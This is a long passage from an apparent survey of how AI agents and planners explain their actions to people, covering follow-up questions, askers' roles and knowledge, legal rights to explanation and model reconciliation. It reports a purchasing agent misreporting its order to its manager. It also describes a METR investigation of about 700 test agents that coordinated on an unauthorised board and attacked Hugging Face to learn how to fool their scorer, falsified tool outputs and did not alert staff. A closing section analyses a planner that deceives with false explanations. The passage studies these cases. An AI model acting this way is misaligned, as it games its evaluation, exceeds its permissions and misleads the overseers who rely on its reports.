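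If the software is 80% sure, a wrong answer would have to be more than five times as bad as a clarifying question for asking to be worthwhile. Designers can only estimate these quantities, but the formula explains why the same uncertainty calls for different behaviour in different cases. A misunderstanding about the choice of seat wastes a few seconds of the traveller's time, but if she is deciding whether to dispute a charge, it could cost her the fare.

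Software can also make a wrong guess about a question less harmful by stating the guess in its answer. If the software says "I chose the 7 a.m. flight rather than a later one because it was £200 cheaper", the traveller can see at once whether it misunderstood her. The planning system does this by showing how it interpreted a question before giving the planner's answer.

When the software does have to ask the traveller what she meant, it should offer her options, such as "Do you mean why I chose this flight, or why I booked without checking with you?" This is easier to answer than "Please clarify your question", which leaves her to work out what was unclear when she may think her question was clear. The options should come from the trace where possible, because it shows which flights the agent saw and whether it ever asked for approval.

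### Follow-up questions

Some follow-ups require only new wording. The system that Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues built for robots can make an explanation shorter or clearer on request, using the account it has already retrieved. But if the traveller replies "Why does the airline have that rule?", she is asking for a new reason, which the software has to look up. If the software treated her reply as a request for rewording, the language model might make up a reason.

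Follow-ups also depend on earlier turns for their meaning. If a user asks about visiting Alice and then asks "Can you enforce it?", the software needs the first question to work out that "it" means the visit. Fouilhé and colleagues therefore give their models the earlier conversation, but start a new one for each version of the plan so that answers about the new plan don't include facts about the old one. The booking agent needs a similar precaution, because "the flight" may refer to a different booking after each change.

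Half of the conversations in their study ended after one question and one answer, though the average was 4.3 turns. People who continue often ask why something is impossible and then how to make it possible. The planning system therefore gives both the conflicts and the corrections to the model that writes the explanation, even if the question needs only one of them. Likewise, when the traveller asks why her ticket is gone, the booking agent could also check whether the airline will restore it, in case she asks that next. It should still wait for her to ask before it restores the ticket.

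## The asker's role and purpose

Two people can ask the same question about the same action and need different answers, because they plan to do different things with them. Suppose an office manager tells a purchasing agent to buy 50 desk lamps from the cheapest approved supplier that can deliver by Friday. The company has approved two suppliers, Alder and Birch. The execution trace is short:

1. The agent requests a quote from Birch. The quote tool returns £1,450, with delivery on Thursday.
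2. The agent requests a quote from Alder. The tool returns an empty list.
3. The agent writes, "Alder has no offer. Birch can deliver in time."
4. The agent orders 50 lamps from Birch.
5. The agent tells the manager, "Ordered from the cheapest available supplier."

Alder would have charged £1,200 and could also have delivered on Thursday. The tool's log shows that it waited five seconds for Alder's reply, then returned an empty list instead of an error. The agent is supposed to consult the manager after an error, but the tool never reported one. When the developer restores Alder's quote and reruns the agent 20 times, it buys from Alder every time.

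### What people do with an answer

The manager, the developer, Alder and an auditor might all ask why the agent bought from Birch. The explanation each of them needs depends on what they want to do next.

| Purpose | What the answer has to include |
|---|---|
| Instruct or correct the agent | What it has done, what it got wrong, and what the asker can still change |
| Repair the agent | The first step that went wrong, and how to reproduce the fault |
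| Contest a decision | The grounds for the decision, and who can review it |
| Certify the system | How it behaves over many runs, and which rules it follows or breaks |
| Assign responsibility | Who could have prevented the outcome, what they knew, and whose job it was |

The trace contains most of what the manager needs. The developer also needs the tool's log, because the trace shows an empty list but not why it is empty. Someone certifying the agent can't do so from a single purchase, however well documented, and would want to know how often the agent orders after receiving only one quote.

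Assigning responsibility requires facts that no software records. Suppose company rules require two quotes for any order over £1,000, but nobody built that check into the agent. A longer time limit, a proper error message or the missing check would each have stopped the order. All three therefore have a responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, which doesn't show which team to blame. Blame depends on who had agreed to do what, and on whether anyone knew that the tool hid its errors.

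### Six roles

One way to plan for these differences is to start from people's roles. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) considers who can interpret a system, rather than whether the system is interpretable, and defines six roles. The table applies them to the paper's example of a lender that uses machine learning to judge whether applicants will repay.

| Role | In the loan example | What this person wants |
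|---|---|---|
| Creator | The lender or software company that built the system | To understand the system well enough to improve it |
| Operator | Staff who deal with applicants | To enter the right data and answer queries about the result |
| Executor | Senior staff who decide how the lender uses the result | To make good decisions |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | To know why the lender decided as it did, and perhaps to challenge or change the decision |
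| Data-subject | Earlier applicants whose data trained the system | To know how their data affects it, and what deleting the data would do |
| Examiner | A regulator or ombudsman | To check that the system is safe and lawful, or to investigate past decisions |

The model is useful for finding conflicts between roles before they cause trouble. An applicant would like to know what would lower her risk score, while the lender may worry that applicants will game a system they understand too well. Tomsett and colleagues expect the system's owners to decide how much each role may see. For example, an explanation that compares an applicant with similar past customers could reveal those customers' personal data, so the owners might restrict it to certain roles.

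Examiners make the heaviest technical demands. They may question a decision long after it was made, and Tomsett and colleagues think they should get the same explanation that the system gave, or would have given, at the time. The system must therefore store its explanations along with its decisions, or reproduce them exactly. If examiners want to try "what if" questions, it must also respond as it would have then, which takes a lot of resources if the model keeps learning. For the purchasing agent, this means keeping the tool's replies, the version of the language model, and any explanation the company has already sent to Alder.

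Tomsett and colleagues allow one person to hold several roles. A driver who uses a route-planning app is its operator, the executor who chooses the route, and the decision-subject who sits in the traffic. They disagreed among themselves about who the executor is in their example of a system that advises doctors. The doctor acts on the system's advice and is responsible for the treatment, but the patient decides whether to have it.

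In most of these examples, a person decides what to do with the system's output and can use an explanation to decide well. The purchasing agent, however, places the order itself. Tomsett and colleagues foresaw that machines might take over some of the roles, but an explanation meant to help an executor choose can't help the office manager choose once the lamps are on their way. The agent has to give it to her before ordering if she is to use it for that purpose.

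### Describing goals and knowledge separately

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that roles are a poor substitute for finding out what people know and want, because a role bundles the two together. For instance, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, divide the people involved with a model into builders, breakers and consumers. Suresh and colleagues point out that "consumer" could describe both a doctor and a patient, who probably need different explanations because the doctor knows far more medicine. Tomsett's "executor" has the same problem because it covers both too.

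Classifying people by role can also obscure needs they share. An auditor may want to examine individual cases as closely as a developer does, and people affected by a system's mistakes may notice faults that its developers miss, though designers usually associate debugging with developers. Lawyers and activists may contest a decision that wasn't about them. A person's needs can also change within the same role, as they get used to a system or start using it in a new situation.

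Suresh and colleagues therefore describe people's knowledge separately from their needs. Knowledge can be formal, such as the theory in a textbook; instrumental, such as skill with a tool; or personal, which comes from experience and shared values. Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider setting in which people use the system. The office manager may have no formal knowledge of machine learning but know from experience that Alder's website is slow on Monday mornings, which would help the developer more than most of the trace.

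They describe needs at three levels. At the top are two long-term goals, understanding the system and trusting it. Below these are seven objectives:

- debugging or improving the system;
- checking that it complies with rules;
- deciding what to do with its output;
- justifying an action to someone else;
- finding out how it uses one's data;
- learning about the subject, such as what makes a surgeon perform well;
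- contesting a decision.

The lowest level consists of tasks, such as judging whether a particular output is reliable or detecting mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour. One task can serve several objectives. The developer, Alder and the auditor all need someone to find the mistake at step 2, so that the developer can fix it, Alder can contest the purchase, and the auditor can check compliance. The company can investigate once and use the findings in all three answers.

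The list needs additions for agents. Suresh and colleagues drew it from research on models whose output a person then uses, so it doesn't include correcting a system halfway through a task. It also doesn't treat assigning responsibility as a separate objective. To assess the framework, they used it to classify 58 papers and found that only two described people with personal knowledge of machine learning. This reveals a gap in the research, but it doesn't show that designers who use the framework produce better explanations.

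The full scheme would also be unwieldy. Three kinds of knowledge in three contexts, combined with seven objectives, give 63 combinations, even before allowing for people who fit several at once, and no company will write a separate explanation for each. Roles are a reasonable starting point, and companies need them to decide who may see confidential information. But the asker's purpose should determine which facts go into the answer, and that purpose can change. If the manager cancels the lamp order and then decides to complain to the company that sold her the agent, she will need much of what the developer needed.

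### Four answers about one purchase

The answers below assume that Birch will cancel the order for free until 5 p.m. The italicized words are the same in all four.

- **The manager**, who wants to correct the order: "*The quote tool failed, and the agent took its empty reply to mean that Alder had no offer.* It bought from Birch without comparing prices, so its earlier message about the 'cheapest available supplier' was misleading. Alder would have charged £250 less and can still deliver by Friday. You can cancel the order free of charge until 5 p.m. Do you want to cancel and buy from Alder?"
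- **The developer**, who wants to repair the agent: "*The quote tool failed, and the agent took its empty reply to mean that Alder had no offer.* At step 2, the tool stopped waiting after five seconds and returned an empty list instead of an error, so the instruction to consult the manager did not apply. With Alder's quote restored, the agent bought from Alder in 20 out of 20 reruns."
- **Alder**, which wants to contest the decision: "*The quote tool failed, and the agent took its empty reply to mean that Alder had no offer.* We did not reject you because of your price, delivery time or quality, since the agent never compared them. The office manager can review the order until 5 p.m., and you can contact her directly."
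- **The auditor**, who wants to check the agent against the rules: "*The quote tool failed, and the agent took its empty reply to mean that Alder had no offer.* The order was for £1,450. Company rules require two quotes for orders over £1,000, but no check enforced this and nobody approved the order. The trace, the tool's log and the results of the reruns are attached, with a list of other orders that the agent placed after receiving only one quote."

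Alder doesn't learn Birch's price, which is confidential. The developer doesn't need the cancellation deadline, and the manager can act without knowing about the five-second limit. Everyone learns that the tool failed and that the agent misread the result, because leaving out either fact would suggest a different remedy. If the explanation mentioned only the tool failure, the developer might lengthen the time limit, but the agent could still make the same mistake whenever a quote is missing for another reason.

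### Keeping the answers consistent

Answers to different people may select different facts, but they must not contradict each other. If the company told the auditor that its tool had failed and told Alder that Alder's offer was too expensive, the answer to Alder would be false. The answer to the developer focuses on the tool and the answer to the auditor focuses on the missing check, but both give the same account of what happened.

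An answer can also mislead without containing a false statement. "We bought from the cheapest supplier that gave us a quote" is true, but Alder would probably conclude that it had lost on price or forgotten to reply. The agent's message at step 5 misled the manager in the same way. One test is to imagine each person reading the other three answers. They should learn something new, but nothing that contradicts what their own answer led them to believe.

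The easiest way to pass this test is to establish one full account from the records and take every answer from it. If the company instead asked a language model to explain the purchase from the trace separately for each of the four people, the model might give four different reasons. The account should include how sure the company is of each claim, so that no answer presents a guess as a fact. If the account turns out to be wrong, the company has to correct it for everyone who received an answer based on it.

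### Standards and legal rights

Some askers don't have to rely on the company's goodwill for an explanation. IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering organisation IEEE, sets measurable levels of transparency for autonomous systems. It was published in March 2022, is free to read, and covers non-physical systems as well as robots and vehicles (AI Standards Hub, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*). *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which distinguishes five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

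IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes a draft that sets five levels for each group, from minimally acceptable to stringent. For users, the lower levels require documentation and then interactive training material. Level 3 requires the system to give a brief, immediate answer when the user asks why it has just done something. At level 4, the user can also ask what the system would do in a given situation. Level 5 requires continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs.

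The office manager's question therefore corresponds to level 3. Alder's question doesn't fit as neatly, because none of the five groups covers people or companies the system has made a decision about. Alder might count as a member of the public, or hire a lawyer, but neither category reflects its interest in getting the order reviewed.

People affected by decisions are the main audience for *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, guidance by the UK Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute. It describes six types of explanation, which the company could apply to Alder:

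- Rationale: why the agent bought from Birch.
- Responsibility: who manages the agent, and whom Alder can ask for a review by a person.
- Data: what information the agent used, which in this case did not include a quote from Alder.
- Fairness: whether the agent treated Alder and Birch alike.
- Safety and performance: how reliable the quote tool is, and what the company does about failures.
- Impact: how the agent's decisions affect suppliers, and how the company monitors this.

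A company doesn't have to give all six types of explanation the same weight. Rationale and responsibility matter most to Alder if it wants a review, whereas an auditor would probably ask more about performance. The guidance is a practical aid, and the binding duties come from legislation.

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22, after a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy enough. The Court held that she could require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to produce that result.

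The Court also held that the explanation must be concise and intelligible. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but telling the customer how much the result would have changed with different personal data might be. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets or another person's data, it must give the disputed material to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. Because the explanation must describe how the decision was actually made, a language-model agent could not meet the requirement with a plausible story about how such decisions are usually made.

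This right wouldn't help Alder if it is a company, because the GDPR protects individuals. A self-employed supplier could use it only if the agent had used personal data to make a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Losing one order for lamps probably isn't significant enough.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system. It applies when the deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one for recruitment or for assessing people's creditworthiness. Critical infrastructure systems are also listed there but are exempt from this right. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful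 explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Annex III doesn't cover buying lamps, so Alder has no claim under Article 86 either.

The 2026 Digital Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, makes it less clear when people can start using this right. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postpones the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III. The European Commission's original proposal postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, including Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. It left Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, to start on 2 August 2026. On that wording, a deployer could argue that no system falls under Article 86 until Article 6 applies, which may delay the right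 in practice. Anyone who needs an explanation sooner has a stronger legal basis in the GDPR where it applies.

### Attributing a motive after an incident

An investigator may need to know what an agent was trying to achieve, because different motives call for different remedies. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI for six days.

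The agents might have attacked to steal solutions to their tasks, or to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by the second aim.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. To study the motive, they took the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and had other AI agents label the reasons each one had written down. An agent could receive several labels:

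| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These labels barely separate the two candidates, since at least 86 of the 100 agents must have received both. The conclusion depends more on a second classification, in which the AI analysts chose each agent's primary motive. They chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%. METR warns that the two were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might have wanted to read other runs to learn about the scorer.

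Better support comes from the fact that the agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers to their tasks, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Many were confident that their task was impossible to solve in the intended way. Such an agent has little reason to steal an answer and a strong reason to find out how the scorer works. OpenAI had not actually implemented the check that worried them.

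METR acknowledges that this is uncertain. The investigators did not have time to inspect the labels in detail. The AI analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors elsewhere in the investigation and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 5% of the agents involved were also GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had misrepresented some of what it found. About 7% of the transcripts also contained tool outputs that the agents had falsified, though all the cases METR found were small and obvious tests.

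A deeper problem is that written reasoning is itself a self-report. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, which describes several investigations into misbehaving language models, recommends combining several methods, starting with reading the chain of thought to form hypotheses. The most effective check it found was to change the prompt or the environment and see whether the behaviour changed, although it can be hard to know exactly what a change has altered.

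METR's conclusion is tentative because it could not run such tests on the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. Had the model been available, investigators could have run copies of it in a sealed simulation, telling some exactly how the scorer worked and giving others the solutions to their tasks. If the first group had stopped pursuing the attack and the second had not, the case for METR's conclusion would be much stronger.

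Knowing an agent's motive doesn't establish who was responsible for what it did. In scans of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found strong evidence that agents often recognised they were going beyond their task. A scan of all the transcripts found only three to six real cases of an agent considering whether to alert a person, and none of those agents did. But OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the company's safeguards were adequate. In Malle's terms, METR's report covers the agents' reasons but not the causal history of those reasons, so it can't establish what people at OpenAI should have done differently.

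OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood Research, also published a short summary for a wider audience, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt writes that the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the scorer worked, which agrees with the full report, and identifies the agents' chains of thought as the evidence. But the summary leaves out that AI analysts assigned the reasons and that nobody had checked them closely. Without a sentence saying so, someone who reads only the summary may be more certain of the motive than the investigators were.

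## The asker's knowledge and the level of detail

Two people can ask the same question for the same purpose and need different answers because they know different things. Suppose two travellers are deciding whether to complain that an agent cancelled a ticket before finding a new seat. One knows that the airline forbids two bookings for one passenger, and the other doesn't. Mentioning the rule would waste the first traveller's time, but it may be all the second needs.

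### Model reconciliation

The most exact account of how an explanation depends on the asker's knowledge comes from research on planners, programs that search for the lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) object that earlier planners explained their plans in a "soliloquy", using only their own model of the task. A model lists the starting conditions, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. The asker also has a model, and if it differs from the planner's, the planner's best plan may look foolish to the asker. Model reconciliation explains a plan by correcting the asker's model until the plan makes sense in it.

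Call the robot's model R and the person's model H. C(π, R) is the cost of a plan π in model R, and C*(R) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. A plan that would fail has an infinite cost. The plan needs explaining when

C(π, R) = C*(R), but C(π, H) > C*(H)

An explanation is a set of corrections that turns H into a new model, H′, in which the plan is closer to being the best:

C(π, H′) − C*(H′) < C(π, H) − C*(H)

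The explanation is complete if it closes the gap entirely, so that C(π, H′) = C*(H′) and π is optimal in the corrected model. A minimally complete explanation does this with as few corrections as possible. Chakraborti and colleagues also require every correction to agree with the robot's own model.

Their example is the Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, which may topple if it moves without tucking in its arm and lowering its torso. It has to carry a block to another place. It plans to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move, and put the block down. Its owner sees no need for the second step. She lacks three facts:

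- A: moving requires a tucked arm.
- B: moving requires a lowered torso.
- C: tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

She does know that a separate command lowers the torso. If every action counts as 1, the robot's plan totals 4, and her corrected model changes as follows.

| Corrections she receives | Cost of the robot's plan in her model | Cost of the cheapest plan in her model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 |
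| A | 4 | 4 |
| A and B | The plan fails | 5 |
| A and C | 4 | 4 |
| B and C | 4 | 4 |
| A, B and C | 4 | 4 |

Correction A is the minimally complete explanation: "I can't move until I have tucked my arm." But if the owner later reads in the manual that the torso must be down too, she will think the robot needs a fifth action to lower it, and the plan she had accepted will look wrong. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a monotonic explanation as one that stays complete whichever of the remaining corrections the person learns later. In this example, the smallest monotonic explanations contain two corrections, either A and C or B and C.

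The two pairs are equivalent under the definition, but the owner might prefer one. If she operates the torso herself, B and C would be more useful, because A and C leave out the fact that it must be down. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, notes that people value corrections differently even when the theory treats them as equivalent.

To find a minimally complete explanation, the program starts from the person's model and tries corrections until the robot's plan is the best one in the corrected model. How much this shortens the explanation depends on the task. In block-stacking problems with ten differences between the models, two or three corrections were enough. In logistics problems with five differences, the program needed four or five. The search for one block-stacking problem took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two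 hours with ten.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in a second paper with the same main title, tried the method with people. They simulated a rescue mission in which a robot plans routes through a damaged building and a commander outside has an outdated map. In the first study, 22 people played the robot, and each explained 12 plans by marking changes on the commander's map. The 12 people who only had to show that their plans were correct and the best available mostly marked every difference. The other 10, who also had to use as little information as possible, mostly gave minimally complete explanations. Participants were more confident that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient, and some also explained how the plan compared with other routes.

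In the second study, 27 people played the commander. They earned 50 points for correctly judging whether a plan was the best available, and lost 20 for a wrong judgement and 5 for each explanation they requested. Those who asked for an explanation usually judged correctly, but the study doesn't show how they would have done without one.

The robot could also avoid explaining by choosing a route that was already the best on the commander's map. These routes had an average plan cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's own best routes, which needed an average of 2.5 corrections. People still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the route was the best on their map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, but it also conflicts with their method's assumption that people can find the best plan in their own model as well as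 a planner can.

Reconciliation also assumes that the person is the one who needs correcting, but the owner's map may be newer than the robot's, or she may have a preference that the robot doesn't know about. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) instead treats the person's question as a new constraint on the problem. If a traveller asks why her agent didn't choose a train, the program plans a journey by train and compares it with the flight. Merhout and Inclezan's nurse scheduler answers questions in a similar way. These comparisons suit someone who wants to explore alternatives, but reconciliation is still a good choice when the person has missed a fact.

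Reconciliation also shows only that a plan was the best given the robot's model. That explains the choice if the robot chose the plan by comparing it with alternatives, as a planner does. If an agent reached the same plan by habit or luck, reconciliation would justify the plan but not explain the choice.

### When the asker's knowledge is unknown

An agent seldom has a copy of the asker's model. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) uses the question as evidence of what the person knows. In its example, a Mars rover can sample a rock only if its battery is more than 75% charged. The rover plans to return to base, recharge, drive to the rock and take the sample. An operator asks why it doesn't drive straight to the rock.

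The operator might not know about the battery thresholds, the storage limits, or both. The program therefore considers the full model of the rover and many versions that leave out some or all of these facts. It arranges them in a lattice, with the full model at the bottom and the most abstract version, which omits all of these facts, at the top. A lattice can represent more than a single scale from novice to expert can, because one operator may know only about batteries and another only about storage.

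If the operator had known about the 75% requirement, she wouldn't have suggested driving straight to the rock, so the program can discard every version of the model in which her suggestion fails. It takes the most abstract of the remaining versions and looks for the smallest set of facts that would rule out her suggestion in all of them. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that an explanation that works for a more abstract model also works for the less abstract ones below it, so the program doesn't need to find out exactly how much she knows. Here it only has to tell her about the 75% requirement.

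If the person suggests several alternatives, the program may need several facts to rule them all out. It can find these facts faster than an exhaustive search would by repeatedly choosing the one that rules out the most remaining alternatives per correction to the person's model. In tests on rover problems with four alternatives, this method took 49 seconds on average and found explanations with 11.4 corrections, compared with 204 seconds and 10.9 corrections for an exhaustive search. Including every missing fact would have required about 193 corrections.

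The researchers also demonstrated the approach on a robot that puts away groceries and relies on a person to place a jar of sugar on a high shelf. A novice who asks why the robot can't do this itself learns that the shelf is out of its reach. An expert who suggests a lower grip on the jar learns that the robot would then collide with the table. The answers differ because the questions show how much detail each asker already has in mind.

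The method assumes that the person's model is incomplete but contains no errors. Sreedharan and colleagues did not test the explanations on people. Like the original version, the method needs a formal model of the task, which language-model agents usually lack, but designers of these agents can still use the idea less formally. For example, a traveller who asks why the agent didn't find a seat first probably doesn't know that the airline forbids two bookings. If the trace shows that the agent relied on that rule, the answer should start with it.

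### Separate settings for detail

Once a program has chosen the facts, it still has to decide how to express them. People often speak of a "simple" or "detailed" explanation as if there were only one scale. Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, in *Verbalization* (2016), separate three settings for a robot that describes its journeys through a group of buildings:

| Setting | What it controls | Options |
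|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Vocabulary | Map coordinates; angles, distances and times; left and right turns; rooms, corridors and landmarks |
| Locality | Part of the journey | The whole route; one building or floor; the area around one landmark |
| Specificity | Amount of detail | A general picture; a summary for each floor; every stretch of the route |

These settings define what the researchers call the verbalization space. Suppose the robot goes from office 3201 to office 7416. A member of the research team wants to know about every stretch of the route, described by landmarks. The robot lists seven stages: the office where it started, a corridor, the lift to the seventh floor, a bridge, a kitchen, another corridor, and its destination. A person who walked with the robot wants only a general picture of the seventh floor, described by distance and time. The robot answers, "I traveled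 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

An agent should choose the length of an explanation separately from its vocabulary. A busy engineer may want a brief technical answer from a booking agent, such as the name of the tool that failed and the error it returned. A nervous first-time traveller may want a long answer in plain language. A single scale from "basic" to "expert" would give each of them the wrong length or the wrong vocabulary.

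Rosenthal and colleagues generated accounts of 24 routes at all 36 combinations of settings. Accounts that covered every stretch of a route averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the other settings, and floor summaries averaged 14 to 21. This shows the settings change the text as intended, but nobody tested whether the accounts suited their readers. The accounts also describe only where the robot went. To explain why it took that route, a program would first have to select the reasons, and could then use the same settings to express them.

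*I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) describes a later system that uses a language model to narrate a robot's work in one of three modes. Alert mode covers only what needs the user's attention. Info mode gives a concise summary without numbers or names of parts, and debug mode includes both. Choosing a mode is easier than adjusting three separate settings, but the user can't get technical vocabulary without full detail. The system also keeps a history of what it has told the user so that it doesn't repeat itself. This is a modest form of model reconciliation, because it tracks only what the user has already heard, which is the part of her knowledge that software can record most easily.

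### Whether tailoring helps

All these methods assume that people benefit from explanations that suit them. In *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots*, Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2017) tested whether children and adults prefer different kinds of reasons. At a camp for children with type 1 diabetes, 19 children aged 8 to 11 and 19 parents watched a small humanoid robot describe nine things it might do to help a fictional child called Jimmy. For each action, they chose between an explanation citing the robot's goal and one citing its belief. For example, the robot could explain that it tells Jimmy to take dextrose when his blood sugar is low because it wants to teach him to cope (goal) or because he doesn't yet know how to correct it (belief).

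The median adult chose the goal for seven of the nine actions, and the median child for six. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but it gives little reason to treat the groups differently, because a robot that always cited its goal would have satisfied most people in both. Kaptein and colleagues suggest that the shared preference for goals might reflect shared expertise, because the children and their parents all knew a lot about diabetes. That would fit Harbers's finding that navy instructors preferred goals. It would also mean that age is a poor substitute for finding out what someone knows.

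The explanation people choose in a short session may not be the one that works best in regular use. Kaptein (2020), in *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, reports a later study in which children aged 6 to 14 used a diabetes support system for two and a half to three months. At different times the system gave explanations based on its beliefs and goals, explanations based on emotions, or no explanation. The children followed its suggestions more often when it gave no explanation. Kaptein had not expected this and could not say what caused it.

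Asking a language model to explain something to a ten-year-old or a physicist doesn't guarantee that the explanation will suit that reader. *ELI-Why* (2025) is a benchmark for explanations written for people with different levels of education. In its user studies, language models such as GPT-4 struggled to match the intended level, and their explanations were particularly uninformative for advanced learners. Automated tests on several families of models found that explanations for different school grades often had similar complexity. Newer models than GPT-4 may do better, but designers should still check that requesting a different level changes more than the tone. The benchmark also concerns teaching, where the facts are public. Explaining an agent's actions to an expert requires additional facts from the trace, and without them a more technical style would only make the same answer harder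 to read.

Checking each explanation before the reader sees it can catch such failures. *PONTE* (2026) describes a system that turns technical explanations of machine-learning results into prose. It represents a reader's preferences as a set of numbers, drafts a text, checks it, and revises it if necessary. In tests on healthcare and finance, this process made the texts substantially more complete and closer to the requested style than a model's unchecked texts. People's impressions of the style also agreed strongly with the preferences the system had aimed for. These results show that software can control style more reliably by checking its output, but not that readers with matching explanations understood more or made better decisions.

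The best evidence on that question comes from explanations that address a mistake the reader is likely to make. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built a system that predicts what a person would probably choose and explains how the AI's choice differs. They compared these contrastive explanations with the more usual "unilateral" ones, which support the AI's choice without considering what the person might think. In an experiment with 628 people, the contrastive explanations significantly improved people's ability to make such decisions on their own, without reducing their accuracy while they had the AI's help.

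Suppose an agent recommends a £140 fare that includes a suitcase. A unilateral explanation might be that this is the cheapest suitable fare. In a contrastive explanation, the agent would anticipate that the traveller will notice a £120 fare, and add that a suitcase costs £35 extra on that ticket. She then learns to check baggage charges the next time she books for herself. The agent only needs to know which mistake she is likely to make, not her age or education. Designers without a full model of the asker can start by collecting common misunderstandings from earlier questions. This approach will work less well for someone whose reasoning is unusual.

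### Misjudging the asker

An agent that tailors its answers can misjudge what the asker knows, and a minimal explanation leaves little margin for error. If the Fetch's program wrongly assumed that its owner knew about the tucked arm, it would calculate that its plan already made sense to her and tell her nothing. Underestimating her knowledge can also cause trouble. Suppose the program treats her as knowing none of the three facts, but she has already read that the torso must be down. It gives her correction A, which is true, but the plan now fails in her model because she doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

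Sreedharan and colleagues reduce the first risk by assuming no more knowledge than the question implies. An expert may then have to read something she already knows, but this usually does less harm than leaving a novice confused. *Towards A Robot Explanation System* (2019), like Langley and colleagues, suggests giving a short answer first and more detail if the person asks. This helps only if she realises something is missing, so the agent could name topics to ask about, such as "how the torso works", or state what it has assumed, as in "You probably know that the torso has to be down."

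### What simplification leaves out

A short explanation can leave the asker with false beliefs even if the agent has judged her knowledge correctly. After hearing only correction A, the owner understands the plan but still doesn't know that the torso's height matters. She might raise the torso during the journey to give the robot's camera a better view, and the robot might topple.

Chakraborti and colleagues defend leaving things out. They point out that doctors tell patients less than they tell other doctors, and that schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. The physics comparison is a good one, but it also suggests a limit. Newton's laws are accurate enough for nearly everything a school pupil will do with them, and a teacher can say that they fail at very high speeds. Correction A is likewise good enough for an owner who only watches the robot, but not for one who controls its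 torso. An agent should include a detail if leaving it out could change what the asker does next. If it can't tell what the asker will do, it can say where the simple version stops being true.

### Convenient falsehoods

In model reconciliation, an explanation is complete if the plan is the best one in the asker's corrected model. A false correction can also meet this condition. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that without the requirement that corrections agree with the planner's model, the planner could deceive people with explanations it knew to be untrue.

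The robot would also have a reason to make false corrections whenever it was looking for the shortest explanation. Allowing them adds to the explanations it can choose from, so the shortest one can become shorter but never longer. If rubble blocks three short routes through the damaged building, all starting at the same door, a true explanation of the robot's detour needs three corrections to the commander's map, one for each blockage. The robot could justify the same detour with a single false correction, that the door is jammed. The commander would accept the plan, but might then fail to send rescuers through the door to people just behind it.

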